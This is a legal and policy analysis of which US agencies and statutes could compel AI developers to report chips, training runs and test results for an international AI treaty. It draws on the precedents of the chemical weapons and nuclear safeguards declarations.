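Some duties do not depend on a licence. Exporters generally must keep records of their transactions for five years. Under the Act, the Commerce Secretary must also require Americans and foreigners to provide whatever information is necessary to carry it out. Under its enforcement section, 50 U.S.C. 4820, officials can inspect books and records, issue subpoenas for documents and testimony, and visit companies before granting a licence or after a shipment.

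Export control law carries far heavier penalties than section 705 of the Defense Production Act. A wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. Civil fines can reach twice the value of the transaction. BIS can also ban a company from exporting, which could cost a large developer most of its foreign sales. Failing to file a required report is itself a violation, so these penalties also apply to companies that withhold information.

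ECRA's confidentiality rule would also suit a treaty better than section 705's. ECRA keeps licence applications, required reports and investigation files from the public unless the Commerce Secretary finds that releasing them is in the national interest, whereas section 705 allows release only on a finding that secrecy would harm the national defence. It would be easier for a Secretary to find that carrying out a treaty served the national interest than to meet the section 705 test, although a developer could still claim compensation if its trade secrets reached a competitor.

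| Question | Export Control Reform Act |
|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers items under US jurisdiction |
| What can the government ask for? | Licence applications, transaction records, reports that a licence or rule requires, and other information necessary to carry out the Act |
| How often? | With each application, or as often as a licence or regulation requires |
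| May officials enter premises? | Yes, to inspect records and items, usually with a warrant if the owner refuses |
| What is the penalty? | Up to $1 million and 20 years in prison for wilful violations; civil fines and export bans |
| May the information go abroad? | The Secretary may release it if this is in the national interest |
| When does the power expire? | It has no expiry date |

ECRA has no expiry date, which is a large advantage over the Defense Production Act, most of which has to be renewed every few years or even months. Congress had reason to make ECRA permanent, because the previous export law lapsed repeatedly, and for most of the period from 1994 to 2018 Presidents kept the regulations in force by declaring emergencies.

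Although BIS's authority is permanent, the agency can drop a reporting requirement as quickly as it can impose one, as the brief history of the AI Diffusion Rule shows. Treaty partners could therefore rely on the American government having the power to collect export data, but not on its continuing to use that power.

### Training runs that involve no export

Suppose a company in Texas trains a model with 10^27 operations on its own chips. Its staff are all US citizens or permanent residents, and the company uses the model only for its own research. The training run is ten times the threshold in the 2024 proposed rule, but nothing has left the country and no foreign person has received controlled technology. The company does not have to apply for a licence, keep export records or, under the present rules, file a report. A treaty declaration that relied on export data would omit the run.

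Most leading AI developers employ foreign researchers and sell access abroad. If the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the weights of large models back on the export control list, many developers would need licences to share those weights with some of their foreign staff. BIS could ask in each application how much compute the company had used.

That would produce something like a declaration, but with serious gaps. Officials would learn about a model when the company wanted to share it with a foreigner, often after training had finished, whereas the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires a report before training starts. A company could also avoid reporting by keeping foreign staff off a project.

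BIS could argue more broadly that the Act's general information power lets it survey every large developer, including those that export nothing. Congress told the government to identify emerging technologies that need export controls, and officials can hardly decide whether to control frontier models without knowing what American companies are building.

A court might accept one survey connected with a real decision about the control list. It would probably be less willing to accept indefinite quarterly reports on domestic training, because BIS would be using an export law to supervise domestic activity. ECRA could support parts of an American declaration, such as those covering chips sent abroad and models shared with foreign users, but it is a poor basis for the rest.

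### The cloud customer rule

On 29 January 2024 BIS proposed the rule on cloud companies that President Biden's 2023 order had called for. American providers would have had to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those who trained large AI models that could help with malicious cyber activity. They would have had 15 days to report after learning of such a transaction. They would also have had to make sure that foreign resellers of their services checked their own customers.

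The legal basis was the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. President Trump had ordered identity checks under that statute in January 2021, relying on a national emergency over foreign cyberattacks that President Obama declared in 2015. The Supreme Court's February 2026 tariff ruling weakens this use of the Act less than one might expect, because the statute expressly lets the President require records and reports on the foreign transactions it covers. The emergency lapses unless the President renews it each year.

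BIS had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and it does not appear to have issued a final version since. In June 2026 Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and John Moolenaar, a Republican, introduced a bill that would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to Commerce, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). They would have had less reason to propose this if such reporting had already been compulsory.

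Even if the rule had been finalized, it would not have required a report about an American company that rented the same chips as a Chinese company to train the same kind of model.

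## How chemical and nuclear treaty declarations became compulsory in US law

A US chemical plant that makes more than 30 metric tons of phosgene in a year must file a declaration with the Commerce Department, even if it uses all of the phosgene on site. The State Department then sends the declaration to an international organisation in The Hague. This duty comes from a statute that Congress passed in 1998 to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States had joined the treaty eighteen months earlier, but the government could not compel companies to file declarations until the statute passed.

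### Why ratification does not usually bind companies

The Constitution makes treaties part of the "supreme Law of the Land", but a ratified treaty binds companies as a statute does only if it is self-executing. Other treaties need an act of Congress first. Chief Justice John Marshall drew this distinction in *Foster v. Neilson* (1829), which depended on the wording of a treaty with Spain. The treaty provided that Spanish land grants in Florida "shall be ratified and confirmed", and Marshall read this as a promise that Congress would confirm them later. Four years later, the Supreme Court looked at the Spanish text, decided that the treaty itself confirmed the grants, and enforced the same article without a statute.

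The wording also decided *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the case about the President's memorandum. Police in Texas had arrested José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, for murder without telling him that a treaty entitled him to contact his consulate. The International Court of Justice ruled in 2004 that the United States had to reconsider his case and those of about fifty other Mexicans. The Supreme Court read the United Nations Charter's phrase "undertakes to comply" as a commitment to take future action through Congress and the President. The United States therefore still owed Mexico a duty to follow the international ruling, but US law did not require the Texas courts or anyone else to carry it out. Texas executed Medellín in August 2008.

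A treaty that requires declarations usually also needs a statute. The Chemical Weapons Convention does not specify which office a plant operator in Texas should report to or what happens if the operator refuses. Courts also generally accept that a treaty cannot create a federal crime by itself, so Congress would have to pass a law before the government could prosecute anyone for failing to report.

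### *Bond* and the reach of a treaty statute

Congress has broad power to pass laws that carry out treaties. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the Supreme Court upheld a statute implementing a treaty with Britain on birds migrating between the United States and Canada. Lower courts had struck down an earlier federal bird law as beyond Congress's powers, but the Supreme Court held that Congress could implement a valid treaty even where it might otherwise have lacked authority.

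The chemical weapons statute strained that principle. Besides requiring reports, it criminalized the use of chemical weapons and defined a toxic chemical as any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals. Peaceful uses are exempt, but read literally, the ban covers poisoning someone with a household product.

Federal prosecutors charged Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, under the chemical weapons law after she spread irritant chemicals on a friend's car door, mailbox and doorknob at least 24 times. Bond had learned that her husband was the father of the friend's child. The friend suffered a minor burn on her thumb. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), all nine justices voted to reverse the conviction. Six held that courts should not read the statute to cover an ordinary local assault unless Congress had clearly said so, and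 they did not reconsider *Missouri v. Holland* (1920). The other three would have ruled on constitutional grounds, and one of them, Justice Antonin Scalia, wanted to narrow *Holland*.

*Bond* narrowed the criminal ban but did not change the reporting rules. Those rules are easier to defend constitutionally because they cover commercial production above stated quantities, which Congress can regulate under its power over interstate commerce without relying on a treaty. They would probably remain valid even if the Supreme Court overruled *Missouri v. Holland*.

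### The 1998 Act and Executive Order 13128

In October 1998 Congress passed the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act* as part of a large spending bill. The Act now begins at section 6701 of title 22 of the United States Code. Its central provision, section 401, requires regulations under which everyone in the United States who makes, processes, consumes, imports or exports a chemical covered by the treaty, or proposes to, must keep records and submit reports. The government may ask only for what it reasonably needs to give the OPCW in The Hague the minimum information the treaty calls for.

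The Act made the State Department the national authority but let the President decide which agencies would write the regulations. President Clinton assigned these roles on 25 June 1999 in *Executive Order 13128* (Federal Register, 1999). The order required the Commerce Department to issue the reporting rules by a date set by State, after State had reviewed and approved them. It also made Commerce responsible for obtaining inspection warrants. Within Commerce, the work went to BIS, then called the Bureau of Export Administration.

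The Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations begin at part 710 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. They apply to everyone in the country except federal agencies that are excluded or opt out. None of the rules apply to Defense and Energy department facilities, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Information and Overview of the Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations (CWCR)*.

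### One declaration, from a plant to The Hague

The treaty sorts chemicals into three schedules according to how dangerous they are and how much industry uses them. Schedule 1 includes nerve agents such as sarin, which have almost no commercial use. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which killed many soldiers in the First World War and is now used to make plastics.

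Suppose the Texas site has two plants that make phosgene, and that in 2026 one produced 240 metric tons and the other 25. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Activities Involving Schedule 3 Chemicals* currently requires a declaration from any site where a plant made more than 30 metric tons of a single Schedule 3 chemical in the previous calendar year. The site adds up the output of only the plants that each passed 30 tons, so its total is 240. On the form, it can mark the range from 200 to 1,000 metric tons instead of giving the exact figure. It then certifies the declaration and sends it to BIS by 28 February 2027.

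That is the site's second filing about phosgene in six months, because it also had to declare by 3 September 2026 what it expected to make in 2027. If the site later plans to produce another Schedule 3 chemical above the threshold, it must tell BIS at least 15 days before it starts.

BIS checks the declaration and, if the site did not need to file, returns it without keeping a copy, to protect the company's business information. Otherwise, BIS adds the figures to the national totals and forwards the declaration to the State Department, which sends it to the OPCW, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations*. The treaty gives governments 90 days from the end of the year, so BIS and State have about a month to finish.

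The OPCW receives the site's own declaration, including its production range. BIS combines the site's import and export figures with those of other companies and declares only national totals for each chemical and country. The treaty thus requires plant-level detail only where inspectors would need it.

Because the site made more than 200 metric tons, it is also subject to routine inspection. A site that made 150 metric tons would have to file a declaration but would not be subject to routine inspection.

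A company may not know whether the rules cover one of its products. When BIS proposed them in 1999, one commenter asked for a full list of covered chemicals with their registry numbers. The bureau replied that there were at least 25,000 and that chemists kept inventing more. It offered instead to give a binding answer about any particular chemical on request, and had given 338 such answers by early 2006.

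### Penalties and secrecy

The fines are small. Congress set civil penalties at a maximum of $5,000 for failing to keep a record or file a report and $25,000 for obstructing an inspection, and each day of obstruction counts as a new violation. Inflation adjustments have since raised both maximums. A knowing violation can also bring a year in prison, and a federal court can order a company to comply.

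The reporting fine was half the $10,000 maximum in section 705 of the Defense Production Act, so the reporting requirement probably gets its force from inspections and export licensing. Inspectors can compare a declaration with the plant, and a chemical plant is hard to hide. Many companies that file also need export licences from the bureau that reads their declarations.

The confidentiality rules differ more sharply from section 705. The Act exempts confidential business information from public records requests, but it requires officials to provide information to the OPCW and other member states in accordance with the treaty, and they need not first find that disclosure serves national defence. The government must normally give a company 30 days' notice, and a hearing if the company objects, before releasing its confidential information more widely in the national interest. An official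 who wilfully leaks such information can go to prison for up to five years. The same rules apply to the OPCW's employees, though their immunities as international staff could make them hard to prosecute.

Congress also planned for the possibility that an inspector might steal a trade secret. A company can sue the United States for compensation, even if the person responsible works for the OPCW. Once the company shows a plausible case that its information got out, the government has to disprove it. The President must then impose sanctions for at least ten years on a foreigner whose leak made the United States liable, and can punish a government that encouraged the leak. These provisions address the property objection that Monsanto raised about its pesticide data. They don't prevent a taking, but they establish in advance how companies can seek compensation for one.

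### Inspection by consent or warrant

International inspectors may enter an American plant only after the State Department authorises the visit and notifies the owner, if possible within six hours of hearing from the OPCW. An FBI agent must accompany them. The Act bars employees of the Environmental Protection Agency and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration from joining, so that the visit does not become a search for pollution or safety violations. Inspectors may not examine research, pricing or personnel data unless the treaty requires it.

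The owner can refuse entry "for any reason or no reason", and the government must then go to a judge. For a routine inspection, the judge must promptly issue an administrative warrant if officials show, among other things, that the site has to report, that the OPCW chose it by the treaty's procedures, and that it has not already been inspected more than once that year. The OPCW chooses Schedule 3 sites at random, weighted by geography and by what it knows about each site. Congress thus wrote into the statute the neutral selection plan that the Supreme Court had asked for in *Barlow's*.

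Challenge inspections, which any treaty member can demand at any location if it suspects a violation, are harder to compel. If the American owner refuses, the Act requires a criminal search warrant based on probable cause, and the accusing government may have only secret intelligence that it does not want to show an American judge.

The President can also refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, and samples may not leave the country for analysis. The Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2003) reported complaints from the treaty's supporters that blocking a challenge inspection violates one of the treaty's basic premises, and that other countries might copy the exceptions. These complaints are reasonable, particularly because in 1984 the United States itself proposed inspections at any time and place, with no right of refusal. The limits on samples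 are easier to defend as a protection for trade secrets, but a foreign government that doubted American honesty would not trust an American laboratory's analysis.

### Three years from treaty to declaration

The United States ratified the Convention on 25 April 1997, four days before it came into force. The first industry declarations were due by the middle of that year.

| Date | Step | Time since the previous step |
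|---|---|---|
| 29 April 1997 | The Convention comes into force | |
| 21 October 1998 | The implementing Act becomes law | 18 months |
| 25 June 1999 | President Clinton signs Executive Order 13128 | 8 months |
| 30 December 1999 | BIS's regulations take effect | 6 months |
| 30 March 2000 | Companies' first declarations fall due | 3 months |
| April 2000 | The State Department sends declarations to the OPCW | About a month |
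| May 2000 | International inspectors make their first visit to US industry | About a month |

The April date comes from *Chemical and biological weapon*, a chapter by the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) later gave March, but April fits better with a company deadline of 30 March. The submission was still incomplete on 8 May, when BIS's *U.S. Submits Information for Chemical Weapons Convention; Inspections Begin this Month* (2000) announced that Commerce was still processing information on an estimated 475 sites that made less sensitive chemicals.

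Half the delay was spent waiting for a statute. Smithson, in *Still Rudderless*, a 1999 essay on the treaty's first two years, blamed neglect and political games between Congress and the administration. Most of the next eight months went to a dispute between the State and Commerce Departments. They fought over who would do what, according to the Arms Control Association's *Clinton Signs Order for CWC Implementation*. Congress could have shortened that dispute by assigning the reporting rules to Commerce in the Act. The regulations took only six months, including a public comment period.

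The OPCW had scheduled inspections of American plants for 1999. When it could not carry them out, it moved some to other member countries, which resented the extra visits, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Issues Chemical Industry Regulation*. Several governments, including those of Italy, China, France and Germany, threatened to stop inspections on their territory until the United States submitted its industry declarations, according to Smithson. By May 2000 the OPCW had carried out more than 300 inspections of industrial sites in other countries, including some sites owned by American companies.

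The American delay also hampered inspections. In his *Opening Statement to the Eighteenth Session of the Executive Council* (2000), the OPCW's director-general complained of "artificial limitations" that members had imposed on industry inspections to cope with the delay. He said the organisation could not develop a comprehensive approach to industry until the US declaration arrived.

Smithson also thought the American example gave other governments a pretext for filing false or partial declarations. This claim is harder to establish. In February 2000, 32 of the 129 members had not filed their initial declarations. Liechtenstein and Swaziland filed within two weeks of a new campaign of reminders, so some of the others had probably just not got around to filing.

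The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), a review of the system's first five years, counted more than 640 sites subject to declaration, about 7,400 declarations and amendments, and 67 inspections. An inspection cost a company about $24,000 on average, 55 per cent less than the bureau had predicted in 1999. The most common mistakes seem to have been mundane. For example, headquarters staff sometimes filled in the forms from sales records when the rules asked for production figures.

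### The Additional Protocol on nuclear safeguards

The United States took these steps in a different order for its next large declaration treaty, the Additional Protocol. This is an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Governments developed it after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside the sites it declared. A country that joins must report much more than its stocks of uranium and plutonium, including its manufacture of specialised equipment and some research that uses no nuclear material.

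The United States signed its version in June 1998, and the Senate approved it in March 2004. Congress passed the implementing act in December 2006 as part of a law on nuclear trade with India (22 U.S.C. 8101 and following). President George W. Bush assigned the work to agencies by executive order in February 2008, and they issued their regulations late that year. The government brought the protocol into force only after these steps, on 6 January 2009. It sent its first declaration in mid-2009, within the 180 days the protocol allowed.

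More than a decade therefore passed between signature and declaration, over three times as long as the chemical delay. But the United States was never in breach, because it did not take on the duty until it could make companies comply. The IAEA could also wait more easily than the OPCW. The United States already had nuclear weapons and was allowed to keep them, so an American declaration served mainly to persuade other countries to accept the same burden.

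Three agencies collect the information. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors and fuel plants, collects it from the sites it already regulates. The Energy Department reports on its own laboratories and other facilities. BIS covers most of the remaining private activity, such as factories that make parts for enrichment plants, under rules that begin at 15 C.F.R. part 781. The State Department handles relations with the IAEA. As under the chemical statute, inspectors need the owner's consent or a warrant to visit a private site.

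The main difference is the national security exclusion. The United States can leave out anything that would give the IAEA access to activities of "direct national security significance", or to places and information connected with them, and it alone decides what qualifies. This keeps the weapons laboratories' most sensitive work off the declaration, and the IAEA cannot tell what is missing. Other members could tolerate this because nobody relied on the protocol to limit the American arsenal. They would have much more reason to object if a treaty restricted the same activity that the exclusion let a government hide.

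In 2009, the Government Printing Office mistakenly posted the draft declaration on its website before any foreign inspector had seen it. The President had to send the draft to Congress before it went to the IAEA. It ran to more than 260 pages and described hundreds of civilian nuclear sites. None of it was classified, but officials had marked it as highly confidential.

### The design the two treaties share

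In both systems, one department handles the international side while other agencies deal with companies. The State Department has the diplomats and is answerable if a declaration is late or wrong, while BIS has the forms, the industry contacts and the export files to check companies' answers against. For nuclear sites that another agency already licenses, Congress and the President left the work with that agency and gave BIS the rest, which shows that BIS is not the automatic choice.

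The table puts the seven questions to the two statutes.

| Question | Chemical Act of 1998 | Nuclear act of 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | Anyone in the United States who handles covered chemicals above set quantities | Companies and others doing specified nuclear work |
| What can the government ask for? | Production, use and trade in listed chemicals | Nuclear sites, materials, equipment, research and exports |
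| How often? | Every year, for past and planned activity | Every year, with quarterly reports on some exports |
| May officials enter premises? | Yes, with consent or a warrant | Yes, with consent or a warrant |
| What is the penalty? | Originally up to $5,000 for a missing report; up to a year in prison | Originally up to $25,000 per violation; up to five years in prison |
| May the information go abroad? | Yes, to the OPCW and other members | Yes, to the IAEA, apart from excluded material |
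| When does the power expire? | No expiry date | No expiry date |

When the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force, BIS could already demand information from companies through its industry surveys and export rules. The government used older laws to carry out part of the treaty. Commerce added the new export restrictions to its existing export regulations in May 1999, and it based the import restrictions on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. But for chemicals that a plant made and used inside the United States, the government waited for a new statute, even though the wait put it in breach of the treaty.

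## Which agency could compel declarations under an AI treaty

Suppose the United States has joined a treaty under which every member sends an AI declaration to an international technical body every 90 days. The treaty takes its thresholds from the draft by Scher and colleagues and also asks for test results, as BIS's 2024 proposal did. A developer in Texas that owns 30,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips would have to tell the government:

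- where it keeps each cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, and how many chips of each type the cluster holds
- which training runs above 10^22 operations it has finished since the last declaration or intends to start, with dates and an estimate of compute
- how its models scored on fixed tests of hacking ability and of knowledge useful for making biological weapons.

As in the draft, the company would have to report a training run before starting it. The draft would also require training code and data, so this shorter declaration would be easier to compel under American law.

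Officials could check the chip counts against the declared training runs. At 40 per cent of their theoretical speed, 30,000 B200s can perform about 2 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. If the company declared runs totalling 10^26, the treaty body could ask how it had used the chips for the other half of the time. The company probably used them to serve customers, but it would have to account for that time.

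*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that it would be better for a treaty to count chips than to list data centres. By a 2024 estimate, more than 80 per cent of the power that data centres use goes to work other than AI, so a list of every site above 5 megawatts would consist mostly of buildings with no AI chips. Some of those sites would run the government's classified networks, and officials would not want foreign inspectors to visit them.

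Meters built into chips and cryptographic proofs of how a company trained a model are not yet good enough for governments to rely on, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Treaty designers hope to eventually use hardware to help check compliance, but for now a treaty body would depend heavily on what companies tell their governments.

### Seven agencies and one declaration

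The table compares what seven agencies could obtain for this declaration under the law as of early December 2026. Two of them have strong powers to demand information for other purposes: the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), a statistical agency in the Commerce Department that surveys international investment.

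| Agency and power | Sites and chips | Training runs | Test results | May it send them abroad? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | If volunteered | If volunteered | If volunteered | Depends on its agreement with the developer |
| BIS, section 705 | Yes | Yes | Probably | Only if secrecy would harm the national defence |
| BIS, ECRA | Mainly exported chips | Only with a link to an export | Only with a link to an export | Yes, if the Commerce Secretary finds it in the national interest |
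| State Department | No | No | No | Yes, once another agency has lawfully released them |
| Energy Department | Electricity use, perhaps equipment | No | No | No clear authority |
| NSA | No | If volunteered | If volunteered | Depends on unpublished terms |
| FTC, section 6(b) | Yes, for an economic study | Probably | Possibly | Not to a treaty body |
| BEA | Foreign investment and trade in services only | No | No | National totals, or with the company's written permission |

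#### CAISI, the State Department and the NSA

CAISI is the best qualified of the seven to judge the test results, but a developer can refuse to give it anything. The State Department would almost certainly send the finished declaration. Companies that make or export weapons must register with it, and it has compulsory powers over them, but its weapons list does not cover general-purpose AI models.

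The National Security Agency has no power to make a private developer file a report. A standing executive order also forbids it and other intelligence agencies to collect foreign intelligence to learn about Americans' domestic activities. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 directs the NSA and the Energy Department, among others, to work with industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI, which could include joint testing and information sharing, according to the Congressional Research Service.

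The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the administration's testing framework voluntary "in name only". Companies may well feel unable to refuse, but officials could not sue one that did. The framework might also get in the way of a treaty. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, points out that nobody outside the framework knows whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The NSA could be much more useful for checking what China had declared.

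#### The Energy Department

The Energy Information Administration, the Department of Energy's statistical agency, can require energy suppliers and major energy consumers to answer surveys. A site with 30,000 B200s would draw roughly 50 to 60 megawatts, so a large AI data centre qualifies as a major consumer. Electricity figures could reveal that a site had declared too few chips, but they would not show which models the company had trained there.

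The agency tried something similar in early 2024, when it sent cryptocurrency miners a compulsory emergency survey about their electricity use without the usual public comment period. An industry group and a mining company sued in Texas, a judge blocked the survey within days, and the agency agreed to destroy the answers it had received. An agency rushing to meet a treaty deadline could make the same mistake of skipping public comment.

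The Energy Department can also use section 705, but only for its energy duties, so Congress would have to give it a broader role in AI. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a Senate bill, would do so. Developers could not deploy an advanced system until they had met the requirements of an Energy Department testing programme, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). The bill's stated purpose is to give Congress evidence for future regulation. The bill would suit the third part of the declaration, particularly since the department's laboratories already help to test models for nuclear risks.

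#### The Federal Trade Commission

Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act lets the commission order companies to file annual or special reports on their organisation, business, conduct and management. The commission can use this power to study an industry even if it doesn't suspect anyone of breaking the law.

On 25 January 2024, the day before BIS issued its survey, the FTC sent section 6(b) orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to learn how cloud companies' investments in AI developers affected competition. The five companies had 45 days to provide their agreements, explain how the partnerships influenced decisions such as product releases, and describe the competition for inputs such as computing power. A year later, FTC staff reported that the deals required developers to spend much of the money they received on the investor's cloud services.

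The commission has also used section 6(b) to collect reports year after year. In the 1970s it made about 450 large manufacturers report their sales and profits for each line of business, and a federal appeals court upheld the programme in 1978. The power has no expiry date and does not depend on national defence, so the FTC has a better claim to collect AI data than its usual work suggests.

The Federal Trade Commission would still struggle to compel this declaration. Section 6(b) mentions annual and special reports, so the commission would probably need a new order for each 90-day filing. The FTC Act's definition of a corporation leaves out genuine nonprofits, which could exclude some universities and research institutes. The fine for ignoring an order is about $700 a day, or roughly $250,000 a year, but a court can also order the company to comply.

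Disclosure is harder, because the FTC may not publish trade secrets or confidential commercial information. It can share some confidential material with foreign law enforcement agencies, mainly to fight fraud, but a technical body that counts AI chips would not qualify.

#### The Bureau of Economic Analysis

BEA conducts compulsory surveys under a 1976 statute, now called the International Investment and Trade in Services Survey Act. Its survey of American investment abroad for 2024 covered every US person or company that owned at least 10 per cent of a foreign business. They had to respond whether or not BEA had contacted them. BIS's proposed rule would have required the same of developers. Companies that refuse to respond to BEA face fines of tens of thousands of dollars.

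BEA can use these surveys to learn what a developer's foreign subsidiaries spend or how much computing a cloud company sells to foreign customers, but its remit does not cover a data centre in Texas that an American company built for its own research. The Act also restricts the answers to statistical and analytical uses and forbids BEA to disclose a company's figures without that company's written permission. The government gives international bodies such as the International Monetary Fund totals drawn from the surveys, but so few companies train frontier models that totals would conceal each company's figures much less well.

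### What BIS could collect under section 705

BIS could lawfully obtain more of the declaration than any other agency. While section 705 remains in force, BIS could send the Texas developer a questionnaire asking for the location and number of its chips, the compute it used in recent training runs, its plans for the next six months and its test scores. It could ask cloud companies similar questions and compare the answers. It could order all of them to keep records and, with consent or a warrant, visit the data centres.

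BIS could also move quickly, because a request to fewer than ten companies does not normally need clearance from the White House budget office. However, that office's rules presume that a survey addressed to most of an industry reaches at least ten companies, so a developer might object if BIS wrote to nine that made up nearly the whole frontier AI industry.

The draft treaty's low threshold would be a bigger problem. A run of 10^22 operations might cost only $20,000 in rented computing. Thousands of start-ups, companies and university laboratories could afford that, so BIS would need a regulation as well as questionnaires. At the 2024 proposal's threshold of 10^26 operations, a few letters would probably reach nearly everyone required to report.

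BIS would also have to explain why it wanted the information. It could justify the same questions as a study of whether American industry can support the national defence, but a court might see that as a pretext for carrying out the treaty. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court stopped the Commerce Secretary from adding a citizenship question to the census. The Secretary had said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce voting rights law, but the Court found that the evidence did not match this explanation. A developer could likewise argue pretext if internal emails showed that BIS officials had copied their questions from a treaty form.

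BIS would have a stronger case if it actually used the answers for defence planning and sent some of them abroad as a secondary use. Officials could write the study's purpose first, include questions that the treaty did not require and publish findings about the industry. The more closely the questionnaire followed the treaty, the weaker BIS's case would be.

Sending a company's answers to BIS abroad would still require either the company's consent or a finding that keeping them secret would harm the national defence. A developer that consented could give the State Department its own copy. But relying on consent would make disclosure to the treaty body voluntary, so a company that had answered BIS truthfully could still keep that body from learning about an embarrassing training run.

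The United States also could not promise that the declarations would continue. Even if Congress renewed section 705 beyond 11 December 2026, the President who takes office in January 2029 could tell BIS to stop asking for them, and the United States would still owe its treaty partners a declaration every 90 days.

BIS could fill some gaps from its export records. Under ECRA, which does not expire, it could require reports on chips that American companies send abroad. The Harvard Law Review also discusses the sanctions system as a possible basis for controlling access to models. Sanctions law depends on a foreign party or property interest, so it would not help BIS with a training run by Americans on American chips for their own use.

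### An agreement without the Senate

A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, which makes an executive agreement an attractive alternative. An executive agreement is an international commitment that the United States makes without the Constitution's treaty procedure. Most American international agreements take this form, and the President can sometimes make one alone. Other governments can hold the United States to an executive agreement, but it does not usually give American agencies new powers over companies.

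Just Security argues that courts would quickly have blocked the June 2026 order on frontier models if it had created a compulsory permit system without statutory authority. A foreign government's signature on an agreement would strengthen the President's legal position somewhat, but probably not enough to sustain such a system without a statute.

The best precedent for the President is *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981). To free the American hostages in Iran, the government had agreed to move Americans' legal claims against Iran from US courts to an international tribunal. The Supreme Court allowed it, partly because Congress had long accepted that Presidents settle claims of this kind. In *Medellín*, the Court treated that history as the basis for the *Dames & Moore* ruling and refused to extend the ruling. Congress has no comparable history of letting Presidents impose reporting duties on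 companies by agreement with foreign governments.

An executive agreement cannot override a federal statute. In 1948 the United States and Canada agreed that Canadian exporters would send seed potatoes to America only for planting. The US government later sued an importer, Guy W. Capps, for allegedly selling a shipment for eating. In 1953 a federal appeals court held the agreement unenforceable because the President had bypassed Congress's procedure for restricting farm imports. The Supreme Court later decided the case on other grounds, which weakens the precedent, but an agreement that ignored section 705's confidentiality rule would face the same objection.

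The President might find it easier to block a state's disclosure law by executive agreement than to create a federal disclosure law. California once required insurers to disclose policies that they or related companies had sold in Europe before and during the Holocaust. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck the law down because it conflicted with the President's policy of settling such claims through agreements with European governments. If an AI agreement promised companies confidentiality, they might try to cite it to challenge state transparency laws.

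An executive agreement works best when an agency already has the power to collect what the agreement requires. For example, the Environmental Protection Agency has used the Clean Air Act to make about 8,000 facilities report their greenhouse gas emissions, and the government drew on those figures for its reports to the United Nations. President Obama could therefore join the Paris Agreement in 2016 without a new reporting statute. The arrangement was also easy to undo. President Trump left the agreement in 2020, and President Biden rejoined in 2021. In September 2025 the agency proposed ending the reporting requirement for most of the facilities, and in January 2026 Trump left the agreement again.

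An AI agreement that relied on section 705 would have the same weakness, with worse confidentiality rules. Such an agreement could work for a modest first declaration, perhaps one limited to chip exports, national totals and the government's own supercomputers. If the agreement also limited the armed forces or their weapons in a militarily significant way, a 1961 arms control statute would require a treaty or further legislation.

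Congress could solve both problems with one ordinary law that approved the agreement and required companies to report. Such a law needs a simple majority in each house, though in practice ending debate in the Senate usually takes 60 votes, which is fewer than the 67 needed for a treaty when every senator votes. The law could also give BIS or another agency its powers from the start.

### What a new statute would need

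The chemical weapons Act already contains much of the language an AI statute would need, including a duty to report, inspection by consent or warrant, and permission to send reports to an international body. An AI statute would need larger penalties and earlier reports, because a company could finish a training run between two declarations. It would also need thresholds that an agency could lower as well as raise, since training methods improve and treaty members may agree on tighter limits.

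The FRONTIER Act is the most developed bill. The table shows how well it meets these needs, based on the July 2026 text in U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

| A treaty statute needs | The July 2026 FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|
| An official to receive reports | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
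| Duties on developers and owners of chips | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; no duty on chip owners as such |
| Notice before training starts | None; developers publish a report by the time they deploy a model |
| Thresholds that can move both ways | The Under Secretary may only raise them |
| A right of entry for officials | None in the section-by-section summary |
| Serious penalties | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
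| Permission to send reports abroad | None in the section-by-section summary |

The bill would require more of larger developers. All frontier developers would have to report serious safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over three years would also have to register, publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and undergo a yearly audit. The largest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion, would have to hire a licensed private assessor with access to unredacted records.

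Several of these provisions would help with a declaration. Under the bill, later fine-tuning counts towards the 10^26 threshold, so a company could not avoid the rules by calling each stage a separate run. A violation that lasted 90 days could cost up to $90 million, compared with $10,000 under section 705. The government would learn from the register which large developers existed.

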